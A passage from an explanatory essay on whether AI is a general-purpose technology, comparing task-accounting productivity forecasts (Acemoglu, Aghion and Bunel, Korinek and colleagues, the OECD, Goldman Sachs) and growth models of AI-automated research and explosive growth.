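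Quantum computing ranked last for spread across industries. Job postings mentioning it rose from 95 in 2010 to 6,436 in 2019, but they became no less concentrated. The increase may also overstate the growth in quantum computing work, because many of the postings probably just listed fashionable skills. In 2019, 74% of them also mentioned the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet), which has little to do with quantum computers. One example in the paper is an IBM consulting job in security strategy.

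A technology can score low because it is narrow or because it is young. Machine learning scored 0.78 for all jobs and 0.86 for research jobs in 2010, so the same test would not have picked it out then. The researchers caution that it may also have been too early to judge quantum computing.

### How AI and quantum computing do on the three criteria

By 2026 the case that AI is a general-purpose technology is much stronger than job postings alone could make it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to meet all three criteria. Many people and firms use it, although most firms use it lightly or not at all. The models are improving quickly, and one estimate is that better algorithms alone triple their efficiency each year. Other companies are building products around them, such as coding assistants,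 search tools and new chips. The economists find only small effects on national productivity so far, which is compatible with AI being a general-purpose technology, since steam and electricity went through the same stage.

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, prefer to call AI a "large technical system" rather than a general-purpose technology. Historians use their preferred term for networks of interdependent parts, such as railways and power grids. It describes AI's data centres well, but electricity was both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology, so the choice of label needn't change the forecast.

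Quantum computing clearly meets one criterion, continued improvement, as Quantinuum's recent error-correction results show. It does not yet meet the criterion of wide use, because it has no commercial application, and the inventions it might lead to in chemistry or materials are still mostly hopes. This may be because the technology is young, but sceptics say the reason is that quantum computers are specialised tools with a known advantage on only some problems.

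Optimists can reply that general-purpose technologies often look specialised at first. Steam engines spent decades pumping water out of mines. Even in 1870, almost half of Britain's steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, and very little was in agriculture. Engineers built some of the first electronic computers to break codes and calculate the paths of artillery shells. The laser, which began as a laboratory device with few obvious uses, now appears on some lists of general-purpose technologies. And if a quantum computer helped chemists find a better battery or fertiliser catalyst, industries that never use quantum computers could benefit too.

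The sceptics have the better argument at present. Almost every industry needed motive power, so steam spread as it became cheaper. The yearly cost of a horsepower in Britain fell from £33.50 in 1760 to £4 in 1910. A lower price would not spread quantum computers in the same way, because even a free and perfect one would have no known advantage in running a payroll or writing a letter. Wide use would require new algorithms, which mathematicians may or may not find. The battery example is a reason to expect large benefits but not wide use, since a tool such as the electron microscope can lead to valuable products even if few industries own one.

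Until such algorithms appear, forecasters should estimate quantum computing's value from the particular problems it could solve, rather than starting from the growth figures for steam, electricity and computers.

### How the comparison goes wrong

Steam, electricity and computers are chosen for comparison because they succeeded. A fairer reference class for a promising new technology would include everything that once looked equally promising. Goldfarb and colleagues name six recent technologies that researchers had described as general-purpose: machine learning, cloud computing, blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and the internet of things. On the 2019 evidence, they thought the claim unlikely for the last four, at least in their current form. Two out of six is a crude success rate, but it is a better starting point than a rate based only on successes. Web 2.0, once a fashionable name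 for interactive websites, did even worse as a skill in demand, with job postings that mentioned it falling from 20,246 in 2010 to 3,627 in 2019.

The opposite mistake is to define the class so broadly that it means little. The economists Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw include technologies as varied as the waterwheel and the factory system. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

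The delays are an even weaker basis for a rule, because they depend heavily on the start date chosen. Crafts puts the delay before the main effect at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the start of the era to 1971, 25 years before the boom of the late 1990s. Continuing this series would give AI a delay of a decade or so. But if the count for steam starts with Thomas Newcomen's engines, which were pumping mines by 1712, the delay is nearly 140 years. If the count for computers starts with the first electronic ones, in the 1940s, it is about 50.

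The timing of AI's main economic effect also depends on which start date is chosen. A 40-year delay would put it in 1996 if AI began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, in 2052 if it began with the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, and in 2062 if it began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

A better approach is to ask what caused each delay and whether the cause still applies. Steam engines had to become efficient enough to compete with water power, and electricity required new factories. Much of that delay doesn't apply to AI. It needs new data centres, but its users mostly need only the computers and internet connections they already have, and a company can release a better model to all of them on the same day.

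It does not remove the need to reorganise work, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Measured productivity may even fall during this stage, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) expects AI's effect to arrive faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, if computers are a guide, but without the spectacular growth some enthusiasts predict.

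In 1999, David and Wright pointed out that computers had been spreading at almost exactly the same pace as electric motors a century earlier, but warned that this could easily be a coincidence. A technology's path depends on decisions that firms and governments have not yet made.

### Whether AI belongs in the class at all

Some people accept the account above of steam and electricity but still think the comparison is wrong. Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually change societies gradually. But he adds that AI could become more revolutionary if it ends up replacing human labour.

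Past machines replaced workers at particular tasks. Power looms ruined Britain's hand-loom weavers, for example, and real wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose. Eventually, new technology also created work that people did better than machines, from engineering to operating telephone exchanges. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. If AI could do the new jobs too, there would be no such effect, and the number of workers would no longer limit how much an economy could produce. None of the three past cases shows what would happen then.

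The other difference is that AI may do research. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", rather than rapid growth in the short run. AI may be another such method. Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, citing, among other examples, the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. If AI also speeds up AI research, each advance could speed up the next in a way that steam engines never allowed. Economists study this possibility with separate models.

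The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and adapting organisations and laws. They expect the later stages to take decades even if the inventions come quickly. A hospital, for example, cannot hand over diagnosis the day a better model appears, because somebody has to test the model and take responsibility for errors. As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time specifying and supervising its work, so human labour would remain necessary.

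Much of the economy is also physical. Kishtainy notes that a complete takeover would require AI to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's tests of whether growth was about to explode, most of which were far from being met. The tests used data from before current AI systems, so they are now weak evidence about AI's capabilities, but they still show how far the economy had to change.

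The normal-technology view is most convincing for hospitals, courts and building sites, and less so for mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the result and people can use it without first reorganising an industry. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether fast progress in such fields can remove bottlenecks elsewhere, for instance by producing robots that can do physical work.

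An unsure forecaster can give each view some weight. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies and adds 1.5 points a year at its height, and a 10% chance that it replaces labour generally and adds 20. The most likely result is 1.5 points, but the average is 3.35, and about 60% of that average comes from the unlikely case. Steam, electricity and computers provide reasonable evidence for the 1.5-point estimate but very little for the 10% probability.

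## Estimating AI's effect from the tasks it changes

Forecasts based on how much earlier technologies added to growth use almost no information about AI itself. The usual alternative is to start from the work people do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide from September 2026, uses the example of a nurse. AI might chart patients' vital signs and help draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe them. If economists can estimate how much AI saves on each task and what share of the economy that task represents, they can add up the savings. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing method in studies of AI and productivity.

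### Adding up the savings

The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of spending. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 of output and spends $20 of it on preparing tax returns. If AI cuts that cost by 25%, it frees $5 of labour and equipment for other uses. That is 0.5% of output, so TFP rises by about 0.5%.

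Hulten's theorem can be used to estimate the total benefit of cheaper tax returns without working out how they help each shop, farm and hospital. This works, at least when markets work well, because what businesses pay for an activity already reflects how much they need it.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. His estimate multiplies four inputs:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{exposed share of GDP} \times \text{share worth automating} \times \text{cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

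The labour share is needed because the cost savings come from studies of workers, and wages are only part of what a task costs.

In his calculation, about $20 of every $100 of US GDP is in tasks exposed to AI. Firms will find AI worth using on 23% of that, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the $4.60, or $2.46. AI saves 27% of the labour cost, which is 66 cents. TFP is therefore at most 0.66% higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

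Many articles, including the one by AI Frontiers, give Acemoglu's total as 0.71%. That figure comes from a 2024 version of his paper, which used a labour share of 57%. The published version uses 53.5%, and the other three inputs are the same. The resulting difference in the total is too small to matter in practice.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get an estimate about ten times as large. They start with $60 in exposed tasks. Half of that is worth automating, which leaves $30, and labour accounts for $17.10 of it. A 40% saving on that labour is $6.84, so TFP rises by 6.8% over ten years.

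Korinek and colleagues define the inputs a little differently. They begin with the $60 of each $100 that goes to labour. In their "substantial" scenario, AI can do 30% of that work by 2030, worth $18, and people use it for 40% of that, worth $7.20. Multiplying by a saving of 0.45 gives $3.24, or about 3.2% of the original $100. The 0.45 is a natural logarithm, equivalent to a 36% fall in cost. Their lowest figure, 0.30, is equivalent to a 26% fall, close to Acemoglu's 27%.

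The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the three papers side by side and converts their totals to annual rates. The last three columns show the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share worth automating, or in use | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
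| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product of the four | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.72% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Published TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Multiplying the top two rows gives the share of work that AI affects. It is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 4% in the modest scenario. For Aghion and Bunel it is 30%, the same as in the extreme scenario. The extreme scenario's gain is about twice Aghion and Bunel's because it assumes twice the saving per task. It also assumes the gain arrives by 2030 rather than the mid-2030s.

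### Where the inputs come from

Acemoglu's 20% exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether language models could greatly reduce the time that tasks take. The 60% comes from a 2023 study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% is not a share of GDP, but assume that the share of GDP would be similar.

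Both studies predate the models that now solve open research problems. A later paper, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of US GDP. Occupations around the 80th percentile of earnings are the most exposed, and AI could affect about half of their work.

Records of actual use also suggest that 20% is too low. Tasks with significant work-related use of Anthropic's Claude already made up about 14% of US work in late 2025, by Korinek and colleagues' measure. That measure covers only one company's AI, gives half weight to uses where AI only assists, and ignores tasks with little use. People can use AI for a task without saving much, but 20% is still hard to defend as a ceiling for the mid-2030s.

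The 23% share worth automating is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated it for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that the estimate is a poor guide to language models and that prices will fall. Svanberg and colleagues had calculated that if costs fell 50% a year, about 80% of the tasks would be worth automating after ten years. Aghion and Bunel put the share at 50%, which corresponds to costs falling about 22% a year, the recent rate for computing power according to a 2022 study.

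A task can be worth automating long before most firms automate it, so adoption surveys are a useful check. According to US Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues, 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. But these firms use AI for only some tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that people used AI for 10% of the work it could do in mid-2026. This figure is a judgement, but it suggests that adoption is currently well below both 23% and 50%.

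The estimates of cost savings come from small experiments with the tools of 2023. One found a 40% gain for professionals doing writing and analysis. Another found a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant, rising to about 25% after three months. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of 40% and 14%. Aghion and Bunel used 25% instead of 14% and added a study of programmers that found a 56% gain, so their average is 40%. Acemoglu had left out the programming study because its task was so narrow.

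Some more recent evidence suggests larger savings, and some suggests smaller ones. Korinek and colleagues start from savings of 0.30 to 0.45 in log units, based on field trials and leading firms up to 2026. They also cite an estimate of 1.6 from conversations with Claude, which would mean a fall in cost of about 80%. People tend to bring AI the tasks it does well, so the average saving is probably much smaller. Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025) reports that AI tools often save considerable time early in a task but almost never produce a final version of the quality people want. Any time people spend correcting the draft has to be subtracted from the saving.

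*AI Economics* (2026) shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of evidence. Acemoglu's accounting framework implies a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year when applied to Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses data from Claude.

The labour share is the least disputed input. It fell to a record low of 53% of US income in the second quarter of 2026, on the measure cited in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Using 53% instead of 60% would lower the gain in the substantial scenario only from 3.2% to 2.9%.

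Putting the mid-2026 starting values of Korinek and colleagues into the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38% so far:

$$0.60 \times 0.14 \times 0.10 \times (0.30 \text{ to } 0.45) = 0.0025 \text{ to } 0.0038$$

That is already 40 to 60% of the gain Acemoglu forecast for a whole decade. The result depends heavily on the assumed 10%, and nobody has detected a gain this small in national statistics. But if the starting values are roughly right, his forecast will probably be too low.

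### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones on which forecasters disagree by the largest factor. The table starts with Acemoglu's 0.66% and replaces one input at a time with Aghion and Bunel's figure.

| Input replaced | From | To | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
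| Exposed share | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.4% |
| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.71% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for almost half of the tenfold gap, and the share worth automating accounts for another third. No single input explains the whole gap. Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic about all four, and the differences multiply.

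In the 2026 scenarios, by contrast, exposure rises by a factor of 2.5 between the modest and extreme versions, the saving by 2.7 and the share in use by 3. Multiplied together, these make a twentyfold difference. Adoption contributes slightly more to it than either measure of what AI can do.

Aghion and Bunel also tried the least and most favourable figures they could find for every input, and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points of TFP a year. The low end is almost the same as Acemoglu's forecast. Their central estimate of 0.68 points equals about 1 point of labour productivity, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1.3 they got separately by comparing AI with electricity and computers.

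### Goldman Sachs, the OECD and Penn Wharton

These institutions published figures in different units. Converted approximately to TFP, they compare with the other forecasts as follows:

| Forecast | As published | TFP points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | Productivity and GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Modest scenario | TFP up 0.7% in six years | 0.12 |
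| OECD economists | TFP growth up 0.3 to 0.7 points | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Substantial scenario | TFP up 3.1% in six years | 0.51 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP up 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity growth up 1.5 points | About 1.0 |
| Extreme scenario | TFP up 13.4% in six years | 2.10 |

Penn Wharton's exposure figure is twice Acemoglu's, and its result is also roughly twice as large. Arnon forecasts that the gain will grow from 1.5% by 2035 to almost 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, but that AI's contribution to annual growth will peak in the early 2030s and then fall to less than 0.04 percentage points. Korinek and colleagues group a Penn Wharton forecast from 2025 with their substantial scenario, although Arnon's 1.5% by 2035 is much closer to their modest one.

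The OECD range, published in spring 2025 and quoted by Conversable Economist, updates the one in Cunningham's list. The OECD's economists start with savings on individual tasks, as Acemoglu does, but calculate them industry by industry. They then model how industries buy from one another and how workers move between them. If AI makes software much cheaper but barely changes nursing, people may not want enough extra software to keep all the programmers busy, and more of the workforce ends up in jobs like nursing. This makes the total smaller than adding up each industry's savings would suggest.

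Goldman Sachs used a simpler calculation in 2023. It estimated that about two-thirds of jobs were exposed to AI to some degree and that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. Aghion and Bunel's formula would give the bank's 1 point of TFP only if firms found AI worth using on about 73% of exposed tasks instead of 50%. That assumption is demanding but not absurd if prices keep falling. The bank's ten-year period begins only after businesses have widely adopted AI, so slow growth in 2026 does not contradict its forecast.

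Readers can make their own estimate by choosing among these inputs. For example, combining Penn Wharton's 40% exposure with Aghion and Bunel's 50% share of exposed work worth automating, and keeping Acemoglu's other two inputs, gives a gain of 2.9% over ten years. This is 0.29 points a year, at the bottom of the OECD range.

### The three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues also use their inputs to calculate AI's effects on jobs and incomes. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62% of workers, and everyone else. In their calculation, AI affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations. The "no AI" column shows the same economy without AI, growing 2% a year.

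| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
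| Wages in other occupations | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because companies respond to better technology by investing more. In the modest scenario, the capital stock is 2.3% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns 40% of income, so the extra capital adds about 0.9% to GDP on top of the 0.7% from TFP, for a total of 1.6%.

In the extreme scenario, the economy is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn about the same. Their share of income falls to 45%, and 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large is roughly 60% of the economy without AI. Income also shifts from cognitive workers to other workers, because AI makes electricians and care workers relatively scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, could restore cognitive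 workers' income.

Some of these results depend on assumptions unrelated to AI's abilities. If investors supplied little extra capital, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. If capital were available without limit at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher. The unemployment figures depend on how fast wages adjust. If cognitive workers' pay could fall immediately, only 2.6% of them would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower.

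Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios and say they are not predictions. The substantial scenario shouldn't be treated as the most likely just because it is in the middle. They also asked 10,980 US adults about the inputs. The answers from the 3,259 who completed every question implied a median GDP gain of 8.6%, with the middle half between 3% and 19%, but this measures only what the public expects.

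Anthropic, which sells AI, published the paper, and several inputs rely on its own data about how people use Claude. The company got comments from outside economists, including Acemoglu, but did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Anthropic lists criticisms it has not yet resolved. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. The model also leaves out recessions, new government policies and rapid progress in robotics.

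The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so GDP figures before then will be of little use in telling them apart. Korinek told Axios that AI's capabilities, its spread and the savings it brings should give an earlier indication, within a year or two.

### Large changes and new products

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small savings. If the cost of preparing tax returns fell by 90%, people would not file ten times as many, so tax returns would become a smaller part of spending and further savings on them would matter less. For some other tasks, demand might grow so much that spending on them rose, and the theorem would underestimate the gain.

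The size of this error depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, meaning that buyers switch relatively little. In the extreme scenario, their full model gives a TFP gain of 13.4%, compared with 14.4% from the simple formula. With an elasticity of 2, their equation for TFP would give about 22%. Published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1. This uncertainty matters for large effects, though much less than the disagreement about the inputs, and it hardly matters for an effect as small as Acemoglu's 0.66%.

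Leaving out new products is more serious. The formula behind the 0.66% counts only savings on work that people already do, so for early steam engines it would have missed the railways. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* does discuss several ways in which AI could raise productivity, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the 2024 version, is organised around four of them.

Korinek and colleagues only partly account for new tasks. In their modest scenario, one new task for people appears for every two that AI automates, which is similar to the US record from 1987 to 2017. In the extreme scenario, no new tasks appear. New tasks affect workers' share of income, but the model gives them no extra value as new goods or services, so its GDP figures exclude any new AI product or service comparable to the railway.

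The best defence of leaving out new industries is that ten years is a short time. Railways came decades after Watt's engine, so the omission might not spoil a forecast for 2035. This argument works better for the modest estimates than for the extreme scenario, in which a great deal changes by 2030. None of these calculations gives much weight to AI speeding up research.

### Better AI and harder tasks

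Estimates made with the formula can also leave out any improvement in AI after the studies they rely on. Acemoglu's estimate mostly depends on what AI could do, and what it cost, in 2023 and 2024. Aghion and Bunel partly avoid this problem by assuming that prices fall, and Korinek and colleagues assume that all three AI inputs rise, at least in the two larger scenarios.

Jones and Tonetti, economists who study automation, explain that a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. The two economists estimate the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more across the industries they studied. At that rate, an automated task would cost about 26% less after ten years than if a person had kept doing it. An experiment that measures the saving only in the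 first few months misses this later gain.

Acemoglu can reply that better AI may still be unable to do the remaining work. He distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording or calculating a tax bill, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In a hard task, the right action depends on context, and it may never be clear whether someone did it well. AI Frontiers gives as examples diagnosing a cough, hiring the right person and teaching a class of teenagers. AI can learn easy tasks by trial and error, but it learns hard ones mostly by copying people, so it may struggle to do better than an average person.

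Most of the early experiments measured easy tasks, so Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% could be too high. Korinek doubts that there is a sharp boundary between easy and hard tasks, and expects AI to do increasingly difficult ones as it improves.

AI's successes in medical licensing and bar exams do not settle the question, because exams have answer keys. Its recent results in mathematics do not settle it either, because a computer can check a proof. That makes finding a proof an easy task in Acemoglu's sense, even when it is very difficult for a person. Better evidence would be AI that improved patients' health or pupils' progress over several years in ordinary clinics and schools.

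The distinction between easy and hard tasks is a good reason to be cautious about exposure and about the saving on each task. It doesn't justify keeping the share worth automating at 23%, because that share depends mainly on the price of AI, which is falling. If we accept Acemoglu's view of hard tasks but raise the share to 50%, the gain over ten years is 1.4%, which is twice his estimate but still only 0.14 percentage points a year.

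## Judging whether AI could speed up growth itself

The task-based estimates mostly describe a one-off gain, in which AI makes some work cheaper, output rises, and growth then returns to normal. Forecasts of 20 or 30% growth a year need a feedback loop, where the gains from AI lead to more or better AI. Economists have described two such loops. In one, machines replace workers, so a country can expand its workforce by using its output to build more machines. In the other, AI does the research that leads to further advances, including better AI.

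### Machines in place of workers

Ordinary investment has diminishing returns. A bakery that buys each baker a second oven makes more bread, but a fifth oven adds almost nothing, because the baker has no time to tend it. If the bakery could buy bakers as well as ovens, doubling both would double the bread, and the owner could use the proceeds to double them again.

When machines do all the work, an economy's growth rate is

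$$g = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *Y/K* is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and *δ* is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose a machine worker costs $200,000, equipment included, and produces $100,000 of output a year. If owners reinvest 30% of output and 5% of the machines wear out, growth is 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year. At a price of $100,000 per machine worker it is 25%, and at $50,000 it is 55%.

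The US economy uses about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. At that ratio the formula gives growth of only 3.6%, so replacing workers isn't enough for explosive growth. The machines also have to be cheap compared with what they produce, and stay cheap as the economy builds more of them and uses more land, energy and minerals.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that a loop of this kind has operated before. Growth in world output sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, as more output fed more people, who did more work and had more ideas. The loop stopped when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the past 150 years. AI workers could restore the loop, because an economy can always turn extra output into more of them. Davidson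 concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible if AI becomes capable enough.

The history is suggestive, but estimates of output thousands of years ago are very rough. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, pointed out that a 30-percentage-point jump in growth has no precedent. Even the industrial revolution took about a century to raise growth by one or two percentage points.

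In a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. This is surprising because public debate about runaway growth is mostly about AI improving AI.

### AI that does research

The standard equation for the production of ideas comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In the notation of Korinek and colleagues, who use a version of it, with the subscript on *φ* left out, it is

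$$\dot{A} = \nu R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *Ȧ* is the amount added each year, and *R* is research input, meaning scientists, equipment and computing. The constant *ν* sets the scale. A value of *λ* below 1 means extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

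Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas. That rate rises over time when

$$\lambda\, g_R > (1-\phi)\, g_A$$

where *g_R* is the growth rate of research input and *g_A* is the growth rate of ideas. In words, research has to expand faster than ideas become harder to find.

Korinek and colleagues take *λ* to be 1 and *1 − φ* to be 2.86, based on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. At those values, each 1% increase in the stock of ideas requires 2.86% more research input to keep growth constant. In their model without AI, ideas grow 1.67% a year, so research input must grow about 4.8% a year. It does, because GDP grows 2% a year and the share of GDP spent on research grows 2.8%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes Bloom's summary that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

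Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers doubles every year. Growth in ideas would eventually settle at about 27% a year, which is extremely fast but steady. For growth to keep accelerating without an outside supply of new chips, the new ideas would have to lead to more AI researchers.

Better software can do this, because if a company makes its AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But if software were like the economy as a whole, the company would then need 7.3 times as many researchers (2 to the power of 2.86) to keep improving it at the same pace, so the loop would fade. The loop sustains itself only if that exponent, *(1 − φ)/λ*, is below 1 for software, so that doubling the researchers more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

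Nobody has measured this ratio well for AI software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. It puts the chance at about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which AI and robots build more chips. All three figures are judgements. The two loops with the higher chances need laboratories, factories and power stations, so they would probably start more slowly.

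### When some work stays slow

Both loops weaken if AI can do only part of the work. How much they weaken depends on the elasticity of substitution between different kinds of work. If the elasticity is near zero, production needs them in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine, and an unlimited supply of engines is little use without more wheels. If it is above 1, plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

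Take an elasticity of 0.5, the value in the Korinek model, and divide the economy into two halves of equal value. Let *a* and *b* be the amount of work done in each half compared with today. Output *Y*, also compared with today, is then

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{b}$$

If AI makes the first half free and unlimited, 1/*a* falls to zero and output is 2*b*. If nothing changes in the other half, *b* is 1 and output only doubles. But if all the workers AI replaced move to the other half, and are as good at their new jobs as the people already there, *b* rises to 2 and output quadruples. A fourfold rise over 15 years is about 9.7% growth a year.

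The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. Epoch AI's GATE model uses 0.61 by default.

| Elasticity | Output if the other half stays the same | Output if freed workers move into it | Growth per year over 15 years, if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 time | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 0.61 | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 12.4% |
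| 0.8 | 16 times | 32 times | 26% |

Whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 0.8 greatly affects the result, and published estimates include both. At the pessimistic end, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%. The formula gives the same result if the elasticity is 0.2 and workers do not move.

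A bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but not how fast it rises to that limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, the fourfold rise would mean growth of 32% a year if it took five years instead of 15. After that, improving the free half would add nothing, and growth would depend entirely on the other half. If AI eventually did 90% of the work and everyone moved into the remaining 10%, output would rise a hundredfold. So the two numbers to look for in any model are the share of work that AI can do and how many years it takes to reach that share.

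### What the growth models find

Korinek and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage in about 200 years of automation. In their models, steady automation is compatible with steady growth, because the work that remains becomes a larger part of the economy. If machines take over every research task, growth can accelerate until output becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. If people still have to do some essential task, that task limits growth, even when machines do nearly everything else. Nobody expects infinite output, so a singularity in a model indicates that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

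The GATE model also projects when growth would accelerate. In it, spending on chips and AI research increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which raises output, and some of that output is reinvested in chips. Epoch AI reports that growth in the model passes 30% a year once AI automates roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. Its researchers were surprised to see such large effects so far short of full automation. Growth usually still accelerated with bottlenecks more severe than the default. However, Epoch AI describes the speed of the default simulation as far too aggressive to be plausible, so the automation threshold is more useful than the dates.

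*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one field of research speeds up others, as when better software helps to design better chips, which then run more AI. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns, even if the feedback from software or chips alone would be too weak. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

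The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so its result isn't a forecast of a singularity by 2032. It also isn't independent confirmation of Forethought's odds, because two of the co-authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, did the mathematics that Forethought's article draws on.

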